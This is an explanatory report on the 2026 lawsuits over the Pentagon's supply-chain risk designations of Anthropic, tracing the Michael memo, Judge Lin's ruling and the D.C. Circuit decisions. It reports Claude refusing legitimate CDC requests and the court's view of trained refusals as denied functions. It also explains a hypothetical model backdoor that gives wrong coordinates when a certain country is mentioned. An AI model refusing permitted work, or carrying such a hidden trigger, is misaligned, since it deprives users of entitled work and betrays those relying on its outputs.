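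By late March the Pentagon was defending the designation as limited in scope (Lyskawa, 2026, *DOD Calls Anthropic's Supply Chain Risk Case Premature*). After the D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the Section 4713 designation, MeriTalk reported that contractors couldn't use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it elsewhere. A contractor's accounts department, for example, could keep its subscription.

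### Michael's case that Anthropic might sabotage Claude

Michael's four-page assessment, the Michael memo, was the only analysis behind the designations. The copy Anthropic received was undated, and the government later gave the date as March 2.

Michael argued that Anthropic had tried to give itself an "operational veto" by insisting on terms stricter than the law, and that this in itself met the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. In April, Todd Blanche, the acting Attorney General, said the military "needs full access to Anthropic's models" if they are part of its sensitive systems.

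That is a fair reason to insist on certain terms, or to buy from someone else. But both laws are about sabotage and similar tampering, so the government also needed grounds to think Anthropic might interfere with Claude, and Michael offered several.

He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter it "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it thought the military had crossed one of the company's limits. The Pentagon, he wrote, would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", perhaps with "hidden biases or backdoors". He didn't describe how Anthropic could disable or alter the model. Thiyagu Ramasamy, the company's head of public sector, swore that it couldn't. He compared the company to a chef, who can't alter a cake once it is on the diner's table and has to bake another one.

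The government gradually gave up this claim. On March 17 Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from new versions. The government's lawyers eventually said that live access was "not DoW's true concern" and that the threat was "model poisoning", in which a developer secretly trains a flaw into a model before delivering it.

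A developer could in principle poison a model, for example by training it to give slightly wrong coordinates whenever a request mentions a particular country. Testers who never mentioned that country wouldn't notice the flaw. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version of Claude with prompts like those they expect to use, which makes such a flaw harder to hide but doesn't rule it out.

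But any AI developer could do this, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other companies' black-box models. The government audited its existing Anthropic software for malicious intrusions and has not claimed to have found any. In court, it also cited Anthropic's foreign employees as a concern. Other leading AI companies also have many foreign employees, but the Pentagon said it had more confidence in those companies' leaders. The government's case therefore depended on whether it had good reason to distrust Anthropic in particular.

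Michael's warning about "drift" was weaker. He wrote that Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic. According to the company's undisputed evidence, the models on Pentagon systems don't take in new data this way, and each stays the same until the Pentagon approves a replacement. A fixed model can still go out of date, since its training data won't cover weapons that appeared later. But a newer version would fix that, and the problem has nothing to do with whether the supplier is hostile.

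The memo next accused Anthropic of demanding "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Michael later explained that he was referring to the December 4 meeting, where he says the company demanded that the Pentagon call it to request exceptions. Sarah Heck of Anthropic swore that the company had never wanted such a role, and said it had offered contract language disclaiming "any right to control or veto" the Pentagon's lawful operational decisions. Google's contract reportedly contains almost the same words.

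Michael also complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of Claude during active military operations. He was referring to a comment that one unnamed executive made to a company that supplied software for an operation. Michael didn't say whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job or that using it was legal or right. He also didn't identify anything Anthropic had done to stop Claude from being used.

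The D.C. Circuit took the incident more seriously than the Northern District of California did. It described the incident as a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation, which left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as needed. The Pentagon's unease is understandable, because an officer who hears secondhand that a supplier has doubts can't know where they will lead. But the two sides agreed about the incident by the time of the designations. Michael himself wrote that the existing terms "clearly permitted" the use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before February 27 that Anthropic didn't object.

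The remaining issue was the company's public behavior. Michael wrote that Anthropic had used the negotiations for its own publicity and had acted "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Amodei had argued his case in public, including in an interview with the *New York Times* on February 12, and so had Hegseth. In their emails, Michael and Amodei had both complained about the "noise".

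Michael later cited Amodei's leaked staff memo as further evidence of hostility. But Hegseth signed the designations on March 3, and the article that published the memo was dated March 4. Nothing suggests that he had seen the memo earlier.

The Pentagon's explanation was that the public quarrel had destroyed its trust in Anthropic to safeguard its models. It also said it would have seen the same risk if the company had refused the clause quietly. Anthropic answered that a real saboteur would have accepted the terms without complaint and done the damage in secret. This is a good answer, because a supplier that argues with its customer publicly has told the customer where it stands, though it may be tiresome to work with.

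### The refusals at the CDC

In court, the government relied heavily on the commercial version of Claude having refused prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025. Anthropic told Michael by email that the problem was "now almost resolved". Nothing in the record indicates that the CDC suspected malice or carelessness, or that it was unhappy with the fix.

This is still the government's most concrete evidence, because Claude refused to do an agency's work because of something Anthropic had built into the model. A soldier may not have time to wait for the company to fix such a problem. But Claude refused openly, so the staff knew at once that something was wrong. The Pentagon's own tests of Claude Gov are a good way to find such problems.

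### An email the day after the designations

It is also doubtful that Michael believed his own warning. On the morning of March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designations, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here". He had removed "unlawful" from a section on bulk data collection, and he wanted only one more change, from "only as permitted under" to "in accordance with".

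Such an edit would not reassure someone who feared that Anthropic might poison its models. A kinder reading is that Michael needed Claude and was still trying to get it on acceptable terms, but that would mean he was using the designation as a bargaining tool. Lin concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext, while the D.C. Circuit majority thought the Pentagon had ample support for its decision.

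### How agencies and contractors reacted

Civilian agencies began cutting off Claude within hours of Trump's post. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its AI service for other agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. State Department staff received instructions to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP and strip them out as a sub" (subcontractor). The next day, a Saturday, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude.

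More agencies followed on Monday, March 2. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that his department was ending all use of Anthropic's products, and it had removed them by the end of the week. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause work involving Anthropic's AI. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on March 3 "until further guidance". Elsewhere the order seems to have had little effect. Anthropic conceded that it had no evidence of any action by the Social Security Administration or the Federal Reserve Board, among others.

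How quickly agencies stopped using Claude had little to do with the danger of using it. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which supervises mortgage companies, stopped on the first day, while the Pentagon went on using Claude in military operations for months. This is probably because an office can usually manage without a chatbot more easily than the military can rebuild a targeting system. But officials responding to a threat of sabotage would have done nearly the opposite and removed Claude from military operations first.

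Contractors had a harder time working out what to do. Law firms warned clients that the government's actions might apply very broadly, and some advised military suppliers to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. More than 100 of the company's business customers contacted it with questions and worries. Many defense contractors looked into ending their use of Claude, and concern spread well beyond defense. One partner with a multimillion-dollar Anthropic contract switched to a competing model for its Food and Drug Administration work, even though neither designation covered that work.

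TechNet and three other trade associations told the D.C. Circuit in April that companies had terminated contracts and frozen partnerships. Their members had spent weeks trying to interpret social media posts and changing official statements, and still didn't know what the rules required when an employee had used Claude to help make something the company later sold to the government. A contractor can uninstall Claude quickly but may have no record of which programs and documents Claude helped write.

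## The California lawsuit

Anthropic sued on March 9, 2026, five days after the designation letters arrived. In the complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), the company called the government's actions "unprecedented and unlawful". It asked the federal district court in San Francisco to strike down the designation and make the agencies withdraw their orders. It also argued that every contractor whose views the government disliked had a stake in the case. JURIST's *Anthropic sues US Defense Department over ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the company denied having ties to any adversary.

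Anthropic sued the Pentagon, Pete Hegseth, and 17 other federal bodies and their heads, but not Trump. It made five claims, two of them under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the law under which courts review agency decisions. The table gives the result of each claim in August.

| Claim | Anthropic's argument | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Free speech (First Amendment) | The government punished it for public criticism | Won, except against four bodies that had taken no action |
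| Due process (Fifth Amendment) | The government gave it no notice or chance to respond | Won, with the same exception |
| APA, against the Pentagon | Hegseth's post and the Section 3252 designation were unlawful and poorly reasoned | Won |
| APA, Section 558(b), against the agencies | They had no lawful authority to cut it off | Won against the Pentagon and eight agencies, lost against the other nine bodies |
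| Separation of powers | Trump had no power to bar a supplier from the whole government | Lost |

### The March injunction and the first appeal

Judge Rita Lin held a hearing on March 24 and two days later granted a preliminary injunction, a court order that requires or forbids certain actions until the court decides the case. She called the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to Law360's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War et al* (2026). Lawyers writing for Chambers, a legal directory, noted that she also found Trump's order amounted to "a permanent debarment". Debarment is a formal ban on a company receiving federal contracts, and the government normally has to give notice and hear the company's side before imposing one.

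The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) barred the agencies from carrying out Trump's order and from keeping in force any instruction based on it. It also barred the Pentagon from doing the same with Hegseth's post or the Section 3252 designation. The government had to report by April 6 on how it was complying. Anthropic had to post a bond, which compensates the other side if an injunction turns out to have been wrongly issued, but Lin set it at only $100. The defendants could still do anything that would have been lawful on February 27, before the two posts.

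Hours later, Emil Michael wrote on X that the order contained "dozens of factual errors", Breaking Defense reported. He added that the supply-chain risk designation remained "in full force and effect". He was right about the Section 4713 designation, which Lin had no power to review.

The Justice Department filed a notice of appeal on April 2. The two-page notice gave no reasons, according to California Insider. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, gave the department until April 30 to file papers outlining its case, Newsday (2026) reported.

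The government did not ask the Ninth Circuit for an emergency order suspending the injunction. This is a little surprising if it believed that a supplier to its classified networks was a saboteur, although the second designation made suspending the injunction less urgent. The two sides then jointly asked the Ninth Circuit to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled in the Washington case. Law360 reported on April 24 that Lin had refused to pause her own case in the meantime.

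### The July hearing

Both sides then asked for summary judgment, a final decision without a trial. A judge can grant it when the parties have no genuine dispute about any fact that matters and the law favors one side.

An unusual mix of groups supported Anthropic. The Electronic Frontier Foundation filed its *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) with the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, the libertarian Cato Institute, the First Amendment Lawyers Association and Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group. In another brief, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's measures would discourage professional debate about the dangers of AI.

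Lin opened the July 30 hearing by telling the government that its evidence had, if anything, gotten worse since March. James Harlow, for the Justice Department, then argued that a buyer can take a rifle apart to check that it matches the specification but can't inspect a frontier AI model that way, according to Parloff's live account (*Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, 2026). He said each new version might also contain a guardrail (a built-in restriction) that the developer hadn't disclosed, so the Pentagon had to be able to trust the developer.

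Lin asked whether this was really so different from buying drones, since a supplier could hide a self-destruct component in any shipment. Harlow answered that even ordinary software is easier to examine than a model. That seems right, but Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, pointed out that it is equally true of every frontier AI company's models.

Harlow agreed that a loss of trust alone was not enough. He listed the facts that he thought justified it, including Anthropic's refusal of the "any lawful use" clause, its disclosure of the negotiations, and an executive's question about the use of Claude in a military operation. Lin asked what the executive's question was. Harlow said it was not suitable for the public record, but that it was about whether the use was right, not whether Claude would do the job well.

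Lin also tested how far the argument from trust would go by asking whether the government could cancel the contracts of every defense supplier that had ever criticized the president, on the ground that critics might be anti-American. Harlow said a court should apply the more lenient free-speech test for government contractors, and that the outcome would depend on the facts. He would not answer yes or no even when Lin asked about ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. He may have been protecting the government's position in future cases, but Lin cited his answer in her ruling as a sign of where the government's argument could lead.

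### Whether the government punished Anthropic for its speech

Lin issued the 59-page ruling on the evening of August 27. To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show three things:

- The Constitution protected what it had said or done.
- The government's response would deter a person of ordinary firmness from continuing.
- The protected activity was a substantial motive for the response.

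The government argued that no speech was at issue because the parties had been negotiating a contract, but Lin disagreed. The Supreme Court has held that contract talks can raise matters of great public concern, as it did in 2018 about public employees' unions bargaining over pay. Dario Amodei had been discussing what limits should apply to the government's use of AI, which matters to many people besides the two parties. The government didn't dispute that its measures would deter others.

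In deciding the remaining question, the government's motive, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied heavily on officials' own words. Hegseth had complained of "arrogance", "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in the same post that announced the penalty. Michael's assessment, written three days later, cited Anthropic's public quarrel with the Pentagon as a reason to distrust the company. Judge Lin also thought that announcing the penalty on social media before anyone had prepared the formal findings made little sense except as a way to make an example of Anthropic.

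Some of this evidence is ambiguous. Trump and Hegseth had accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military. Lin took the phrase to mean public pressure, because the private emails had been polite and Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. But Trump immediately added that Anthropic was trying to force the military to obey its terms of service, which sounds like a complaint about the contract. Michael also listed both the contract terms and the company's behavior in the press as sources of risk. Still, Anthropic didn't have to prove that its speech was the only motive, and a document that lists hostility "through the press" as a reason is good evidence that its speech was a substantial one.

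#### The defense that Anthropic had refused a contract term

Once Anthropic had made a prima facie case of retaliation, the government had to prove that it would have taken the same measures anyway, not just that it could have. The government said that Anthropic would have looked just as risky if it had refused the clause without public comment. It pointed out that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years, and that the government had acted only after he refused.

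Lin gave several reasons for rejecting this. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for about two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company security clearances and praised its work. Nobody in the record had mentioned a supply-chain risk until newspapers reported the dispute. The penalties came the day after Amodei published his refusal. She also noted that the government now feared Anthropic might secretly alter its models regardless of its contract, and concluded that signing on February 27 wouldn't have spared the company the penalties.

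The last two points are the weakest. Hegseth had set the February 27 deadline on February 24, two days before Amodei's statement, so the timing fits a response to the contract refusal just as well as retaliation. He had also threatened the designation only if Anthropic refused the clause, so Anthropic could very probably have avoided the designation by signing, whatever the lawyers later argued about hidden alterations.

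Still, the government had the burden of proof and offered little evidence of how it would have treated a supplier that refused quietly. The obvious response to a contract refusal is to stop buying from the supplier. The refusal alone doesn't easily explain why the Treasury and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also had to give up Claude, or why Hegseth told defense contractors to stop all business with Anthropic.

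The continued negotiations could support either side. The government argued that it would not have kept negotiating with Anthropic if the company's speech had been the problem. Lin thought officials were pursuing a private deal and a public punishment at the same time, and that their willingness to sign one after punishing the company made the punishment look more retaliatory. Her explanation fits Michael's friendly email of March 4 better than the government's does.

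#### Why a buyer's freedom did not excuse the measures

The government has more freedom to respond to speech when it acts as an employer. Under the *Pickering* test, named after a 1968 Supreme Court case, a court weighs the employee's right to speak against the government's interest in running its operations efficiently. In 1996 the Supreme Court extended the test to independent contractors, in the case of a trash hauler who had criticized county officials. The Pentagon wanted Lin to treat Anthropic the same way, as a contractor whose customer had lost confidence in it.

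Lin held that the test didn't apply because the government had used its sovereign power to govern, not merely its power as a buyer, which is what a county uses when it dismisses its trash hauler. Trump had shut Anthropic out of every federal agency, Hegseth had tried to stop private companies from dealing with it in work unrelated to the military, and officials had publicly labeled it a danger to the country. Lin reasoned that a public example is meant to influence others, in this case other AI companies and defense contractors, and that this has little to do with managing a contract.

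In her ruling, Lin treated it as conceded that actions beyond keeping or ending contracts fall outside *Pickering*. In Parloff's account, Harlow was more guarded. He said that warning third parties not to deal with a company was closer to regulation than to contracting, but declined to give a categorical answer about Hegseth's ban. He also argued that Lin should assess Trump's and Hegseth's actions separately because each man had different powers, but she assessed them together. This matters because the designation alone, which was limited to purchases for national security systems, looks much more like a buyer's choice than the three measures combined.

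As a precaution, she also applied *Pickering* and reached the same result. She accepted that protecting national security was a legitimate interest, but found that the measures went far beyond any reasonable response to a hypothetical risk that Anthropic would secretly corrupt a model. They even covered agencies with no role in national security. She also found the government's fear hard to believe, given its discussions with Anthropic about the company's new Mythos model.

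The government's most useful precedent was a 2026 Ninth Circuit decision about an executive order that federal employee unions had challenged as retaliation. The appeals court rejected the challenge because the order had a legitimate basis in national security and contained no hostile language; the hostile remarks were in accompanying talking points. Lin distinguished the case, reasoning that Trump and Hegseth had put their hostility into the challenged measures themselves. That distinction is strong for their two posts but somewhat weaker for the formal designation, whose stated purpose was national security, although its supporting papers included Michael's complaints about the press.

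Lin found retaliation, so she did not decide Anthropic's other arguments that the government had discriminated against its viewpoint and punished it for petitioning the government.

### What notice the government owed

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking away liberty or property without due process of law. Damage to a company's reputation triggers this protection only if the company also loses something it has a legal right to, a combination courts call "stigma-plus".

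The classic example is a Wisconsin law that let officials post excessive drinkers' names in shops and forbade anyone to sell them liquor. The Supreme Court held in 1971 that people were entitled to a hearing before their names were posted, because the posting both shamed them and changed what they could legally do. On August 18, 2026, nine days before Lin's ruling, the D.C. Circuit applied the same idea to Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". The listing had harmed Hesai's reputation and made it ineligible for certain government contracts.

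Lin thought Anthropic's position was similar. The government had officially labeled it an adversary and taken away its right to be considered for federal work. The government's lawyers answered that the company's revenue had grown in the spring, so it couldn't have suffered much stigma. But that growth came after the March injunction blocked most of the measures. Anthropic's undisputed estimate was that, without the injunction, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other clients connected with the Pentagon, and billions of dollars in total 2026 revenue.

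The Pentagon should therefore have told Anthropic that it was considering the designation, shown it the unclassified evidence, and let it reply at least in writing before deciding. The government can skip these steps in a real emergency, such as when it freezes a suspected terrorist group's money without notice because the group might otherwise move it. Here the government showed no comparable urgency, and it already controlled whether any new version of Claude went onto its systems.

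Hegseth warned Amodei on February 24 that he might designate the company, but he gave Anthropic no facts to answer. If Michael had sent Anthropic his assessment on March 2, the company could have corrected the main claim, that it might interfere with Claude after delivery. The government later dropped that claim.

The government replied that Anthropic could have asked the Pentagon to reconsider or gone to court afterward, and that Section 3252 lets the secretary limit what he discloses. Lin accepted that the government could lawfully make many Section 3252 designations without warning, especially when the target is a foreign enemy without constitutional rights. But Anthropic was a domestic company that did substantial business with the federal government. The government had also filed its entire record on the court's public docket, which made it difficult to argue that secrecy had prevented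 it from showing Anthropic the evidence.

### Why the designation broke the supply-chain law

The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban on contractors' business with Anthropic. But it argued that the post announcing the ban had no legal force and so was not a final agency action that a court could review. Lin answered that Hegseth had addressed contractors directly, told them the ban applied immediately and called the decision final. She added that if an agency could escape review by showing that it had no authority to act, courts could never strike down the actions that most clearly exceed an agency's powers.

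On the designation itself, Lin had to decide whether Anthropic was an "adversary", as Section 3252 requires. She read the law as aimed at covert acts such as inserting malicious code, whereas Anthropic had openly asked for contract terms and explained its reasons. She wrote that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by asking awkward questions or bargaining stubbornly, even if the Pentagon trusts it less as a result.

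The government asked the court to defer heavily to its predictions about security, as judges usually do. Lin said that even with the greatest possible deference, she could find no articulable reason to suspect Anthropic of planning sabotage. If distrust were enough, the secretary could use the law against any supplier he found arrogant, and the protections Congress created for government contractors would mean very little.

 

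The Pentagon had also conceded procedural errors, chiefly that Hegseth's letters to Congress did not discuss milder measures and that the risk assessment came from the wrong under secretary. Its lawyers called these errors harmless because there was "no doubt about the Secretary's commitment to his course of action". In arguing this, they came close to admitting that Hegseth had made up his mind before he saw any evidence. Under the test Lin applied, an error is harmless only if it clearly had no effect on the procedure or the decision. Lin thought Hegseth might have decided differently with fuller information, and that nobody could know what Congress would have done with a proper explanation.

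Lin also found the designation "arbitrary and capricious", the APA's term for a decision without adequate reasons. Officials may start with a preferred outcome, as an administration did in an immigration decision that the Supreme Court upheld in 2022. But that agency had spent six weeks reconsidering the matter, whereas Michael wrote his assessment one business day after Hegseth's post. The only supporting document from before the post was a contractor's preliminary due diligence report dated February 26, two days after the ultimatum. Lin found no evidence in it of the risks the Pentagon later described.

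Lin concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext because of the haste, the procedural errors and the government's changing account of the danger. She relied on the Supreme Court's 2019 census decision, which requires agencies to give their genuine reasons. Michael's March 4 email was not part of the Pentagon's official record, and courts reviewing agency decisions rarely look beyond that record. Lin admitted the email as evidence of bad faith, but said she would have reached the same conclusion without it. That makes the ruling harder to overturn, because an appeals court could exclude the email and still uphold the result.

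### What Anthropic lost

Anthropic's broadest argument was that Trump had no power to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin rejected it because the company had mentioned several procurement statutes only in passing and had not shown that the president clearly lacked constitutional authority for such an order. Under Supreme Court precedent, a claim that a president has exceeded a statute is not automatically a constitutional claim. Rejecting the argument made little practical difference because Lin could still stop the agencies from carrying out an order that violated the First and Fifth Amendments. Her ruling leaves open whether a president could issue a similar order for reasons unrelated to speech.

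Anthropic also lost part of its claim against the civilian agencies, which described their removal of Claude as "internal IT housekeeping". Lin rejected that description for eight of them because they had cut off Anthropic in direct response to Trump's post. MeriTalk lists the eight as the Treasury, State, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the General Services Administration, the Office of Personnel Management, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Housing Finance Agency.

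The departments of Health and Human Services, Commerce, and Veterans Affairs, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and NASA won on this claim because the record showed only interim steps, but they lost on free speech and due process. The Social Security Administration, the Federal Reserve Board, the National Endowment for the Arts, and the Executive Office of the President won on every claim because Anthropic had no evidence that they had done anything.

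### What the ruling forbids and allows

Lin decided that Anthropic should receive a declaration that the measures were unlawful, the cancellation of Hegseth's post and the Section 3252 designation, and a permanent injunction. She left the exact wording to a separate order. She said the injunction was necessary because canceling the Pentagon's actions would not stop other agencies from resuming Trump's ban or prevent new retaliation.

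Lin refused the government's request to send the designation back to the Pentagon for correction and leave it in force meanwhile. Harlow had said at the hearing that the Pentagon would probably repair any defects and reach the same decision. The D.C. Circuit had allowed something similar for Hesai, but it had found only procedural errors in that case. Lin had found that Anthropic didn't meet the legal definition, which the Pentagon could not fix by correcting its procedure. She also refused to delay the injunction for seven days, because the government had complied with the March order for five months without identifying any harm from it.

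The Pentagon can still choose its suppliers. It can let Anthropic's agreement expire, lawfully end it early, or replace Claude on classified networks with models from OpenAI and Google. Lin also noted that the department could use its ordinary purchasing powers to remove Anthropic's products from national security systems. It may not restore the Section 3252 designation that she struck down, or require a missile maker to stop using Claude in its accounts department to keep its military contracts. Purchasing decisions must also comply with the Constitution, so canceling a contract to punish criticism could break the law even without a designation.

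The ruling did not affect the Section 4713 designation, so Anthropic still could not return to Pentagon work. The D.C. Circuit later upheld that designation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Lin's orders mattered more for Anthropic's civilian business. Mongan told her in July that most agencies were still working with the company and that, as far as it knew, none had canceled a contract since the March injunction, although two had paused theirs.

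### Criticism and the prospect of an appeal

Anthropic welcomed the decision and said it wanted to work "productively with the government", according to *Judge* (Huamani, 2026). The White House did not immediately comment.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, made the most substantial criticism the next day. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) agreed with Lin that the words "national security" can't end judicial review, and accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he argued that a company can't become part of the military's systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". In his view, a supplier that can withhold, change or attach conditions to an important technology creates an operational risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage.

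Thayer is right that a supplier's restrictions can harm a commander even if the supplier doesn't intend it, as when a model refuses an urgent request. Lin answered that Section 3252 deals with a narrower danger, and that the Pentagon has other ways to avoid a supplier whose terms it dislikes. Anthropic also couldn't withdraw or change a model it had already delivered. Thayer's argument supports buying from someone else, and perhaps asking Congress for a broader law, but it doesn't show how an open disagreement over contract terms satisfies the law Hegseth used.

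Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. Federal rules generally give it 60 days from the entry of judgment to do so. By early December, there were no public reports of an appeal from the August ruling, and it is unclear whether the government filed one.

The earlier appeal, against the March injunction, was still on hold at the Ninth Circuit when Lin ruled in August. Anthropic's request for the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its decision, reported in Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, may prolong the hold. Even if the Ninth Circuit resumes that appeal, it may have little left to decide, because a permanent injunction normally replaces a preliminary one. To overturn Lin's findings on retaliation, the government would ordinarily have to appeal the August judgment.

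## The Washington lawsuit

On March 9, the day it sued in San Francisco, Anthropic also petitioned the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. Challenges to a Section 4713 designation go straight to that court, as Hickey (2026) explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*.

The Washington lawsuit went directly to three appeals judges, who worked from the Pentagon's record and written statements by both sides. Most federal cases begin with a trial judge, who gathers evidence and makes findings that an appeals court may later review.

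Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic. They came from 149 former judges, former Defense Secretary Leon Panetta, retired senior officers, employees of OpenAI and Google, and a group of Catholic moral theologians, among others. One outside brief, from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, supported the Pentagon.

### The April refusal to suspend the designation

On March 11 Anthropic asked the court to suspend the designation until it had decided the case. In ruling on such a request, judges usually consider who is likely to win, whether the applicant will suffer harm that a later victory can't repair, and how a suspension would affect the other side and the public. Judges Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused the request on April 8 in a four-page unsigned order.

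The judges' main reason was that the balance of harms "cuts in favor of the government". They saw "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" for Anthropic. On the government's side, they saw the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict", as the United States was at war with Iran, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

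Anthropic had given evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, which seems like more than a contained harm. But Lin's injunction had already blocked the measures that could have ruined the company, so the judges were probably right that the remaining harm was smaller.

Their account of the harm to the Pentagon is more doubtful. Suspending the designation would not have forced the military to use Claude, which would be a serious imposition, as National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* acknowledged. The Pentagon could have kept replacing Claude, as it could under Lin's order. It would mainly have lost its quickest way of keeping Claude out of its contractors' work.

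The Justice Department had also argued that the court had no power to suspend the designation, because the statute doesn't expressly grant that power. The judges avoided that question.

The order was more cautious than acting Attorney General Todd Blanche suggested when he called it a "resounding victory for military readiness", as MeriTalk reported. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", and they scheduled the hearing for just six weeks later. But one passage, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), was a bad sign for the company's free-speech claim. The judges wrote that the "impetus for the determination" was Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms, not anything it had said in public.

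### The May hearing

On May 19 the same three judges heard Kelly Dunbar for Anthropic and Sharon Swingle for the government. In its written argument, the government had asked them to respect Hegseth's "considered national-security judgment". It said courts owe officials the most deference when those officials are predicting threats, according to Law & Crime.

The judges pressed both sides. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, reported that they asked about relying on a "black box" and whether the Pentagon had milder options. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* described the hearing as having gone badly for Anthropic overall.

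Henderson, the clear exception, called the Pentagon's actions a "spectacular overreach", as Whitford (2026) reported in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*. She also said, "For the life of me, I don't see any evidence of maliciousness". President George H.W. Bush appointed her, and President Trump appointed Katsas and Rao. She doesn't consistently oppose the administration, though. Law & Crime noted that in another recent case she was the only judge on her panel who was receptive to the government's arguments.

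The court asked for more written argument two days after the hearing. On June 3 Hegseth refused to reconsider the designation. The judges then joined Anthropic's first petition with a second, apparently against that refusal. When the majority later dismissed Anthropic's complaint about notice, it relied on Hegseth's refusal.

### How restrictions became "manipulation"

On September 25 the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Rao joined. According to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by the technology trade association CCIA, Katsas wrote that judges owe the Pentagon "more deference" when it assesses national security. The majority therefore asked whether the Pentagon had enough support for thinking that Claude posed the kind of risk the statute describes, not whether Claude was dangerous.

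Katsas got to that kind of risk in roughly five steps:

1. The statute covers what "any person" might do, so the supplier needn't be foreign or hostile.
2. To "manipulate" a product can simply mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" it.
3. To "deny" a function means "to decline to grant or allow" it.
4. Anthropic trains Claude to decline certain tasks, so it controls the product in a way that denies some of its functions.
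5. Anthropic also trains every new version, and the Pentagon will need new versions, so the risk doesn't end with delivery.

Suppose an intelligence analyst asks Claude to build profiles from purchased location data, and the current version does it but the next one declines because Anthropic has trained it to take privacy more seriously. On the majority's reading, Anthropic has manipulated Claude so as to deny a function, even if it announced the change months earlier and most people would approve of it. Katsas wrote that he had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

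The argument works best for restrictions built into the model. The two limits were only contract terms, which don't change how software behaves, but the majority seems to have connected them to the model through Anthropic's control over training. The contract showed what the company didn't want Claude to do, and training gave it a way to make a later version refuse.

This was also Katsas's answer to Anthropic's strongest factual point, that it has no "back door or remote 'kill switch'" in the models it has delivered. He replied that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". That's fair, since a model that never changes soon falls behind. But if a new version refused work the military needed, the Pentagon could reject it after its usual tests and keep the old one for the time being. The delayed upgrade would do real harm, but much less than losing an AI system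 during a battle.

### The refusals and the Venezuela operation

The D.C. Circuit reasoned that the risk was more than theoretical because Claude had earlier refused requests from government users, such as those at the CDC, and the Anthropic executive had asked about a military operation abroad. Press reports in the court record linked the executive's question to the January 3 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and said Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about how its technology was used.

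Emil Michael had written that the episode "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. The majority didn't need to decide who was right. The Pentagon's uncertainty about whether Claude would perform as needed was enough, because the law is about risks and doubt is a large part of any risk.

Under such a lenient standard, the evidence probably supports the Pentagon's doubt. It doesn't show much more, because neither episode involved Claude Gov refusing a task during an operation, which is what Michael had warned about.

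On milder measures, Katsas accepted that Hegseth could prefer "a clean break" to the delay and expense of checking how each major contractor used Claude. This reasoning has some force because Claude had reached the Pentagon largely through other companies, so much of its use would have continued if the Pentagon had only ended Anthropic's own contract. But a total ban is almost always simpler to run than a partial one, so if simplicity is a good enough reason to choose a total ban, the requirement to consider milder measures won't stop many bans.

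### The notice and free-speech claims

Katsas held that any mistake in skipping the normal notice period was harmless. Anthropic had replied after seeing the Pentagon's supporting material, and Hegseth had rejected its reply in June. Because the company had already "mounted a failed challenge", it could no longer show that an earlier chance to object would have helped.

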